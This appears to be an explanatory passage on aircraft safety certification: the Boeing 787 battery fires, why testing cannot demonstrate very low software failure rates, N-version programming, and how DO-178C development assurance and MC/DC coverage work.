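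The 2024 rule requires applicants to include the scheduled checks that their safety analysis relies on among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits. But if meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit would require complicated work on the flight line, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes, the FAA may accept a longer interval between checks for a significant latent failure so that a proper maintenance facility can do the work. The FAA decides this by judgment because it has no figure for human error in either case.

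### The Boeing 787 battery

A calculated failure probability can be far off when the parts are new, as Boeing's estimate for the 787's lithium-ion batteries was. When Boeing proposed them in 2004, no airliner had permanently installed rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA decided that its existing rules did not cover the batteries' hazards and wrote special conditions with nine requirements.

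According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing classified a battery failure that released smoke and fire as catastrophic, and one that released smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent, meaning release its hot contents, about once in 10 million flight hours.

On 7 January 2013, workers found smoke and flames from a battery on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery failed. Cells had vented in both cases, and the worldwide fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. The predicted rate implied about 0.005 events in that many hours. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are a small sample, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is more than 40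 times the predicted rate. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the second event, compared the same prediction with three actual events.

The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by GS Yuasa, which also made the 787's batteries. None had failed. GS Yuasa had no service history for the new cell, and it argued that a cell's failure rate depends more on its mechanical design and manufacturing process than on its chemistry. That is a reasonable argument for starting with the old cells, but in its analysis GS Yuasa did not compare how the two kinds of cell were used or in what conditions. When NTSB investigators visited the factory after the fire, they also found that the final inspection could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside a cell, either of which could lead to a short circuit.

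Besides the problem with the rate, Boeing's analysis treated overcharging as the only known way for a battery to catch fire, and Boeing designed protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. The company expected a short circuit inside a cell to cause nothing worse than smoke from that cell. Investigators concluded that in Boston a short circuit in one cell overheated it, and the heat spread to the other seven. Even if engineers calculate every probability in a fault tree carefully, the result omits any failure path they did not include.

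Boeing's expectation rested partly on a single test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a preproduction battery, and the neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. The test battery was not electrically grounded, as it would be on the aircraft. The Japan Transport Safety Board considered this the reason the heating had not run away, and it found that the fault tree left out the risk of heat spreading between cells. *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), from the aviation news service AIN, reported the further criticism that Boeing had not considered what would follow if one of its assumptions was wrong, or designed the battery to limit the consequences.

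After the FAA grounded the American 787s, Boeing modified the battery, enclosed it in a stainless steel box and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The box and duct protect the aircraft even if engineers have again underestimated how often a cell will fail.

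## Why testing cannot demonstrate one failure in a billion hours

A longer test might have exposed the 787 battery's weakness, but no practical test would expose a failure that happens once in a billion hours. Engineers can estimate such a rare failure rate for hardware by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. A computer program has no parts that wear out, so they have to measure its failure rate by running it and counting failures.

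### The arithmetic of a test without failures

A program can have a failure rate even though it does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs in the same state. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explained that the randomness in its failures comes from outside the program. A faulty program fails whenever certain inputs arrive, and nobody knows when the weather, the sensors and the crew will next produce them.

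Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−rT</sup>. If r is 10<sup>-9</sup> and the test lasts 3 billion hours, the chance is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. A program that fails at least that often would therefore complete the test without a failure at most one time in 20, so a tester who sees no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10<sup>-9</sup>. For 99% confidence, the test has to last 4.6 billion hours with no failures, or 6.6 billion with one.

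The table applies the 95% calculation to the limits for the four severity classes that have one.

| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig | Time on 1,000 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| Hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
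| Catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier flies 60 million hours in its lifetime. Even if a particular failure never occurred in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, which is 50 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

### More copies and faster tests

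In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for a system's first failure. They assumed a failure probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

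Copies are cheaper if testers run only the software, against a simulated aircraft. A million simulated copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, so computing time may no longer be the main obstacle. But the copies add evidence only if each gets different inputs. Many short runs also miss faults that appear only in long ones. If a counter overflows after 200 days of continuous running, a million copies that each run for four months will never reveal it. The simulation also has to behave like the real aircraft and its computers, and every output has to be checked, which can take longer than producing it.

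Testers can also run a program faster than real time, which works well for systems that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and at that rate the testing would again take more than a million years.

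### Counting on the repairs

As testers find faults and programmers fix them, the time between failures tends to get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend and extends it to the newest version of the program, which nobody has yet run for long. If the curve were trustworthy, testers could claim a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. With ten inputs a second, their target required a probability below 3 × 10<sup>-15</sup>. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the target by removing 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and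 680,000 years. With the model, testers don't have to measure the final version's failure rate, but they still have to find the faults that must be removed to produce that version, and the last of these show up as rarely as the failures they want to rule out.

Littlewood reported the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Frequent faults show up early, and the remaining faults take longer to find and matter less. In a large study of IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

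The latest fix may also have introduced a new fault, and the program's earlier history is no evidence of how serious that fault is. Littlewood's cautious answer was to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair. By that rule, even 3 billion failure-free hours would no longer count after the next software update.

### How much a clean record is worth

The confidence calculation gives the probability that a bad program would pass the test. Passengers care more about how likely the program is to fail from now on, which depends on what people believed about it before the test. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian methods to show that a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only about an even chance of surviving another t hours.

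The result follows from starting with no view about the failure rate, so that every value counts as equally likely. A clean run of T hours then makes high rates less believable, in proportion to e<sup>−rT</sup>. Averaging over the rates that remain gives a simple formula:

chance of surviving t more hours = T ÷ (T + t)

After T hours of testing without a failure, the chance of running another T hours without one is one half. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance is about 99% for another 100 hours, but about 1 in 6,000 for the fleet's 60 million hours. The expected failure rate after the test is 1/T per hour, so it reaches 10<sup>-9</sup> only after a billion failure-free hours.

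An assessor who is more confident in the program before the test will also be more confident after it. For example, the assessor's initial beliefs about the failure rate might follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/b per hour. After T hours of testing without a failure, the expected rate is 1 ÷ (b + T), as if the program had already run for b hours without failing before the test. For the expected rate to be 10<sup>-9</sup> after a test of 10,000 hours, b has to be almost a billion. The assessor must therefore have expected about one failure in a billion hours before the test began, and the test has barely changed that estimate.

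### Tests have to resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the program receives the same inputs in testing as in service, and equally often. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insisted that the two input distributions must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records would probably omit this mode because it has nothing to do with normal operation. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will stop doing its job, however many failure-free hours the supplier has logged.

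They also described software that its developer said did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Tests without a loss of GPS could not have revealed this, and nobody would have thought to include one.

At a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour, very rare conditions matter. Suppose a program always fails in some combination of weather and sensor faults that occurs once in 100 million flight hours. Its failure rate is then ten times the limit, and a test that leaves out the combination will never show it. To include it, the test designers would have to know that it exists and roughly how often it occurs. Running simulations on a million computers does not help, because they include only the conditions their designers put in. If an attacker chooses the inputs, how often they occur in normal service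 is no longer relevant.

### Several programs instead of one

Hardware engineers used redundancy to get around this problem, so software engineers tried something similar. In N-version programming, several teams write programs separately from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Engineers would only have to test for the one-in-a-million rate, which is easy enough to measure.

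Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the failures are independent. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, which were different for each student. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests.

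Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight of them failed. If programs with an average failure rate of 0.0007 failed independently, the chance of eight failing on the same input even once in a million trials would be less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

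The advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, replied that the experiment had tested casual classroom work. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) included rules in the method for isolating teams, controlling their communication and keeping their work diverse. The advocates also cited their own six-version experiment, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

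In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. Their programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They argued that what matters is whether two programs fail on the same input, not how many identical faults they contain. In their own programs, faults that seemed unrelated had often caused failures on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the UCLA one, led to the same conclusion about independence.

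Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on independence. The critics may have been right that stricter development makes joint failures rarer, but in 1990 neither side had a controlled comparison to show by how much.

Two programs can fail together even when their programmers made no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million inputs. But on a hard input the chance that both fail is one in 100, so they fail together once in 100,000 inputs, 1,000 times more often.

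Writing several versions of a program still helps. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 18 times better than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been at most about 0.0000015, so multiplying the individual rates would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 25 or more. Some systems don't need a majority vote. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310, and if they disagreed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected itself and the crew used a backup procedure.

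Butler and Finelli pointed out that better experiments would not settle whether versions of aircraft software fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a joint failure rate of around 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour, when the real rate was 10<sup>-7</sup>. Researchers can observe joint failures only in programs that fail fairly often, and nobody knows whether the pattern they find holds for much more reliable ones.

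According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models have made them cheap to produce. The versions still have to fail on different inputs for the approach to work.

### Modest numbers can still be useful

Littlewood distinguished achieving very high reliability from demonstrating it in advance. He noted that the safety claims made for recent airliners before they entered service had turned out to be justified. Since the 1990s, he and others have looked for claims that testers can support, even if these fall short of 10<sup>-9</sup>.

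One approach is to settle for a more modest figure. Ashmore (2014), of a British defence laboratory, wrote in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that 4.61 million tests without a failure support, with 99% confidence, a failure probability no higher than one in a million per use. His team's test system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish them in about eight minutes. The system could also test every possible input to a very small program within a day.

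Ashmore wanted such numbers because engineers who leave software out of a fault tree, or give it an absurdly low failure rate, may improve the wrong part. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate component fails. The backup's failure probability is 10<sup>-2</sup> and the separate component's is 10<sup>-5</sup>. If engineers assume the program almost never fails, the separate component looks like the main risk. But if the program's failure probability is really 10<sup>-2</sup>, the program and its backup fail together with a probability of 10<sup>-4</sup>, ten times that of the separate component. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show this.

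Ashmore assumed that the tests follow the distribution of inputs in service. He suggested estimating that distribution from design work, users and service data, or testing against several plausible distributions. He also conceded that the method doesn't extend to software that runs continuously, such as flight control software, for which the same calculation would require 4.61 million hours of testing.

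### One channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two modest probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Their system has two channels and fails only if both do. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B does only the essential work and is simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. The assessor estimates the probability that channel B contains any fault at all, instead of how often it fails.

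Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact, the same on every use. If an assessor already knows how often A fails, finding out that B is faulty gives no further reason to expect A to fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, on the pessimistic assumption that a faulty B fails every time A does:

probability that the system fails ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect

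In his 2000 paper, Littlewood gave the example of a reactor protection system with two channels, A and B. The probability that A fails when needed is 10<sup>-4</sup>, and the probability that B is imperfect is 10<sup>-2</sup>. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of 10<sup>-6</sup> on the probability that both channels fail when needed, which would take millions of tests to demonstrate directly.

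In practice, the assessor has only estimates of the two numbers, and the same doubt may affect both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that engineers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, B is certainly faulty and A fails on one use in 100. If they did not, neither ever fails. The average estimates are 10<sup>-4</sup> for A and 10<sup>-2</sup> for B, but the system's failure probability is 10<sup>-4</sup>, the same as A's alone, not the 10<sup>-6</sup> obtained by multiplying the two estimates.

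In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010), Burns and Littlewood argued that this problem largely disappears for timing failures, in which a program finishes its work too late. Engineers can measure how long A takes and calculate the longest time B could take, and these methods share few assumptions. Assuming that the deadlines themselves were correct, they judged that B's probability of imperfection could be below 10<sup>-3</sup>, and that the whole system could reasonably achieve fewer than 10<sup>-7</sup> timing failures per hour.

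A's figure still comes from tests that have to match real use. Burns and Littlewood thought such testing easier for timing, because the measurements tend to cover even program paths that cannot occur in service, and checking whether a program finished on time is simple. B's figure depends on the theory behind the calculation rather than on a sample of inputs, and that theory can be wrong. Burns and Littlewood cited a timing analysis for a data network in cars, published with a proof in 1994. Manufacturers relied on it for at least 20 million cars before anyone found a flaw in 2007.

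To reach 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour with B at 10<sup>-3</sup>, A would have to fail less than once in a million hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about four months on 1,000 rigs, which is expensive but no longer absurd. The combined figure would be only as reliable as the judgment about B.

### Starting from a belief in perfection

The same idea can apply to a single program. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 90% probability that the program has no faults, and the calculation assumes the worst case for everything left unspecified. A 2013 method used this approach to combine operating history with evidence that a program is free of faults, and Ladkin and Littlewood described it as giving "more practical, but conservative" predictions.

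Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the program is perfect, and it then runs for T hours without failing. The worst case is that any faults it has cause a failure about once in T hours. Faults that cause failures much more often would probably have shown up already, and those that cause them much less often would add little to the expected failure rate. In this worst case, the expected rate is about 0.039 ÷ T per hour. It falls to 10<sup>-9</sup> after 39 million hours, compared with a billion for an assessor who starts with no opinion. If the assessor is 99% sure, 3.7 million hours are enough.

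The test hours still have to resemble service. The belief in perfection is less sensitive to this, because a perfect program gives the right answer on every input that its specification covers, common or rare. But the assessor needs a good reason for the 90%, and the tests cannot supply it. In aviation, the natural place to look is the record of how the team wrote and checked the program. DO-178C governs that work but does not assign it a failure rate. Littlewood found surprisingly little data on how reliable programs are when teams follow a particular process, so converting such a record into a percentage still takes judgment.

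## How software is assured through evidence about its development

Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for a program, so regulators rely on development assurance. The more severe a possible mistake, the more rigorous this work must be. The FAA expects it to establish that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one system stays contained.

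### How severity sets the level

The applicant follows ARP4754B and its companion on safety analysis, ARP4761A, to give each function a development assurance level from A to E. The level is normally A if a mistake in the function could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition. It is B for hazardous conditions, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Functions with no effect on safety get Level E. The software that performs the function then gets its own level, which DO-178C calls the software level.

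Independent redundancy can lower the level a program needs. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forward. Suppose it would be catastrophic if they deployed in flight. If one program could cause this by itself, it has to be Level A. If a second program locks the reversers in the air, the catastrophe requires mistakes in both. The applicant may then develop one program at Level A and the other at Level C or higher, or develop both at Level B. Each program must still meet the level required by the effects of its own mistakes, so if a mistake in the lock program alone could be hazardous, that program has to be at least Level B.

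The lower levels are allowed only if the programs are independent, which rules out running the same program on two computers. Even if two teams write different programs to meet the same requirement, a mistake in that requirement can make both fail, so the work on the requirement has to stay at Level A.

Substituting two Level B programs for one Level A program rests on the judgment that two teams are unlikely to make the same dangerous mistake. No calculation shows that the two options are equally safe. Knight and Leveson's experiment only partly supports the judgment, because using separately written programs helped, but the programs did not fail independently.

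### The objectives

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, rewrote it completely as DO-178B in 1992, and finished DO-178C in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes DO-178C as an update of DO-178B, not a substantial revision. DO-178C consists mainly of objectives that the team has to meet. It also describes activities for meeting them, but the team may choose others if the regulator agrees.

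The table gives the number of objectives at each level. The DO-178B totals come from Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

| Software level | Worst effect of a mistake | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives that need independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
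| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. At Levels C and D, only quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans, must be independent. At Level B, 13 technical checks must also be independent, such as whether the source code meets its requirements.

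Levels A and B, the two highest, differ very little in what the team has to do. Level A adds two objectives, one for stricter test coverage and one for machine code that the compiler adds without any counterpart in the source code. It also requires independence for 12 more objectives. Holloway and Graydon concluded that all the differences between the two levels concern how confident people can be that the software is correct.

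### From plans to tested code

The team begins by writing plans for developing the software, verifying it, controlling versions, checking its own compliance, and showing the regulator that it has met the standard. At Level C and above, the team must also set standards for its requirements, design and code. Engineers with delegated authority from the FAA then review the project at several fixed stages, so the regulator can find out before the end if the team has departed from its plans.

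The aircraft's systems engineers give the software team requirements for the software. The team turns these into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do. Suppose the program controls the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing. A simplified high-level requirement might be to raise the spoilers when the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle, or when the pilot pulls the spoiler lever.

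At Level C and above, the team also writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. For example, a low-level requirement might define "on the ground" as a signal from both wheel sensors for at least a tenth of a second. Reviewers check that each set of requirements is accurate, consistent and complies with the set above it.

Some requirements emerge only during the design. For example, the team may decide that the computer should restart if the program stops responding for 50 milliseconds. This doesn't come from any aircraft-level requirement, and a restart at the wrong moment could be dangerous. Under DO-178C, it is a derived requirement, and the team must report it to the engineers responsible for the system safety assessment.

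Programmers then write the code, and at Level C and above reviewers compare it with the low-level requirements. Testers derive their tests from the requirements instead of the code, because someone who works from the code may copy its mistakes into the expected results. They test normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range. Some tests have to run on the intended computer, because the compiler or hardware may introduce errors that nobody could find by reading the source code.

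Throughout the project, the team records which high-level requirement each low-level requirement comes from, which code implements it and which tests check it. Engineers can follow these links downwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested. They can also follow them upwards from a piece of code to find out why it exists. Code without a requirement may do something nobody intended. Engineers can't trace a neural network's individual weights to individual requirements in this way.

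Configuration control ensures that the evidence applies to the version of the program that flies. The team labels every version of each document and file, controls changes, tracks reported problems and keeps the means to rebuild old versions. It also has to control the compiler version, because a different version may produce slightly different machine code from the same source. These objectives apply at every level from D to A.

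Tools need evidence too if the team relies on them instead of checking their results. DO-178B was much stricter about tools that can introduce errors, such as compilers, than about analysis programs, which can only fail to find them. DO-178C added an intermediate class for analysis tools that a team uses to justify skipping other work. Most teams don't qualify their compilers, which is one reason they have to test the compiled program so thoroughly.

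### What the tests leave out

Tests can cover every requirement and still leave some of the code unexecuted. Teams therefore measure structural coverage, usually with a tool that records which parts of the program the tests run. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

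In the spoiler program, the decision is (A and B) or C, where A means that the wheels are on the ground, B that the thrust levers are at idle, and C that the pilot is pulling the spoiler lever. Two tests are enough for decision coverage, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. But a program with "or" instead of "and" between A and B would pass both.

Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

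| Test | A: wheels on the ground | B: thrust levers at idle | C: pilot pulls the lever | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A can affect the decision by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The faulty program with "or" fails test 2, because it raises the spoilers in flight whenever the thrust levers are at idle.

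A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup>. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. The smaller set can miss errors. The four tests above, for example, never make all three conditions true. Suppose the programmer used an "exclusive or", so that the spoilers rise if A and B are both true or if C is true, but not both. The program would pass all four tests, but the spoilers would stay down if the pilot pulled the lever after a normal landing with the thrust levers at idle.

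Coverage can also reveal mistakes in the requirements. Suppose they mention only the wheels and the thrust levers, but the programmer also added a check of the spoiler lever. No test based on the requirements would involve the spoiler lever, so the measurement would show that condition C never affected the outcome. The team then has to find out why the condition is there. If the aircraft needs it, the team has to add the missing requirement, have the safety engineers assess it and write a test for it. Otherwise the condition is an unintended function, and the team has to remove it.

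Rushby pointed out that MC/DC in effect forces a team to write requirements with nearly the same branches as the code, because tests based on vaguer requirements would leave some branches uncovered. MC/DC also draws attention to code that seems unreachable but, as experience has shown, may run in situations the requirements didn't address.

But coverage can't reveal missing code. If both the requirements and the program omit the spoiler lever, the tests can reach 100% coverage even though the program doesn't respond when the pilot moves the lever.

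### Where proof can replace tests

A program that compares two 32-bit readings has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible input pairs. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. If engineers can write the requirement in a precise mathematical notation, they may be able to prove that the code meets it for every pair.

DO-178B allowed teams to propose formal methods, which analyze a mathematical model of the software, as an alternative way to comply. But much of its wording on verification referred specifically to tests, so teams had trouble getting permission to leave tests out. DO-333, one of the supplements to DO-178C, sets conditions under which formal analysis can count in place of tests. According to Rushby, the model has to be a conservative representation of the software, and the method of analysis must be sound, meaning that it may raise false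 alarms but must not miss an error of the kind it looks for.

A proof about the source code doesn't cover errors introduced by the compiler, so the team needs other evidence about the machine code. The team also has to run the program on the intended computer to check, for example, that it finishes on time. If proofs replace tests, the team loses the coverage measurements that the tests provided, so it has to show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the code has no unintended functions.

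### What the service record supports

When Rushby wrote in 2011, no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes, and systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground had largely eliminated a kind of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft had resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its specification. They considered this notable because the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof.

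Software has nevertheless contributed to some serious incidents. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) described two from 2005. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, a logic error in the software left a faulty fuel computer in control although its backup was working. One engine lost power and another began to fluctuate before the crew landed in Amsterdam. On a Boeing 777 near Perth, a software flaw allowed a unit to use an accelerometer it had already recorded as failed. The pilot received simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was close to stalling.

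Rushby noted that the software in such incidents had run for far less than a billion hours, so the failure rate of recent aircraft software might be 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour or worse. He used this estimate to examine why a more careful process should make failures rarer. His answer drew on possible perfection, the idea behind his two-channel argument with Littlewood. More evidence of correctness should make it more likely that a program is perfect, and this limits how often it can be expected to fail:

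probability of failure ≤ probability that the program is imperfect × probability that an imperfect program fails

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the program is imperfect and use tests to limit how often it fails. Aviation regulators, in effect, assume that an imperfect program will fail, so the failure probability they can claim depends entirely on how likely the program is to be imperfect. To claim 10<sup>-9</sup>, they would need to be almost certain that Level A software is perfect.

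Rushby doubted that DO-178B could support such confidence. Aircraft makers also test their software extensively as part of the whole system, though they take no credit for this under the standard. He thought this testing might limit the failure rate of an imperfect program to about 10<sup>-3</sup> per hour. If the overall rate is 10<sup>-7</sup>, the work under DO-178B then has to support only a probability of imperfection of about 10<sup>-4</sup>. The inputs are rough, and Rushby presented the result only as a possibility. But it shows how software could have a good service record even if the process supports a probability of imperfection of about 10<sup>-4</sup> rather than 10<sup>-9</sup>.

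### The dispute over process evidence

The National Research Council accepted that aircraft software had a good record compared with software in fields such as medical devices, but said this didn't show that any particular part of DO-178B was necessary or worth its cost. It cited a 2001 comparison of systems certified to Levels A and B, which found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, many of them serious and related to safety. The Council identified MC/DC as the main difference between the levels and concluded that it did not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects, at least in the software examined.

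In a survey that the Council cited, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12% said that it never did, while 75% called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. Most respondents (76%) also acknowledged that different approving authorities could reach different conclusions about the same kind of evidence.

The comparison of Levels A and B is evidence against MC/DC, but not strong evidence. It wasn't a controlled experiment, so Level A programs may have been harder to write. Developers may also have found errors while writing the detailed requirements needed for MC/DC, before they ran any tests. The survey might not count those errors, although the comparison of finished programs should have shown some of the benefit. The defenders of MC/DC have no controlled study to support their view either.

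The Council's stronger example came from software security. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, yet the system had many vulnerabilities both before and after the evaluation. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before its own evaluation. For the newer system, Microsoft had analysed possible threats and used tools to look for coding errors, which the Common Criteria evaluation did little to check for. DO-178C requires much closer examination of the code, but the example shows that a large file of evidence may have little to do with the failures people care about.

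Rushby offered several reasons to think that the aviation process works, most of which lie outside the standard itself. Investigators study accidents and incidents, and their findings influence later rules. Aircraft designs change slowly. The few companies that build the systems have long experience, and aircraft makers work closely with them. Engineers employed by those companies but approved by the FAA check the work. Rushby warned that the safety record might worsen if manufacturers outsourced more software to companies without this experience, even if they followed the same standard.

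He also argued against replacing standards with safety cases, which are explicit arguments that a particular system is safe. A standard collects the experience of a whole industry, while a single team may write a poor argument without anyone noticing. He cited the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006, whose safety case an independent review found to be worthless. But he still wanted the industry to write down the argument behind DO-178B, because a fixed list of evidence may not suit an unusual system, and without the reasoning nobody can see where the list falls short.

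The National Research Council also kept a role for process evidence. It wanted developers to state their claims about a system and explain how the evidence supported those claims. It expected that evidence to combine tests and analysis with information about how the team had worked.

### The argument that the standard leaves unstated

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, keeping as close as possible to its wording and avoiding guesses about unstated reasons. At Level D, the central argument has two steps: the high-level requirements correctly express the system requirements, and the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. It follows that the program is acceptably safe, provided that the system requirements include everything needed for safety. Planning, configuration control and quality assurance justify confidence in the two steps.

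The argument is reasonable as a whole, but its parts are mostly unexplained. For example, Level D requires engineers to show that high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced. Level C adds that they must be verifiable. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why three checks are enough at Level D but not at Level C. Holloway and Graydon reported that the committee that wrote DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but its members disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each objective should apply to.

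This makes it difficult to replace an objective with something better, because the applicant has to show that the new method serves the same purpose. Holloway and Graydon thought an alternative based on explicit arguments was feasible, and in 2018 the FAA was exploring a small set of "overarching properties" that could provide an optional route to approval. Holloway and Graydon didn't conclude that DO-178C was inadequate. They thought that whether the evidence is good enough depends on the details of a particular project, which is a reason for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

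### Correct code for the wrong requirements

Holloway and Graydon also answered the common criticism that DO-178C confuses correctness with safety. Correctness and safety are different, but if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, a program that meets them is safe. DO-178C leaves finding those requirements to the separate safety process that ARP4754B and ARP4761A describe. A software team that writes its own requirements, as many do outside aviation, would get much less protection from DO-178C alone.

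DO-178C has objectives for checking that requirements are consistent and, at the higher levels, verifiable, but none that directly requires a team to show that the requirements are complete. If the systems engineers forget a hazard, the software team can trace every line of code, reach full MC/DC coverage and still deliver a program that handles the hazard badly. If a failure condition is classified as less severe than it is, the software can also be assigned too low a level, and at Level D a team can meet all 26 objectives without measuring structural coverage.

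The available evidence suggests that the remaining danger lies in the requirements. Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Companies don't publish their internal data, so this conclusion covers only the failures that became public. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise traced all the failures of modern aircraft, including the 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, to the validation of requirements.

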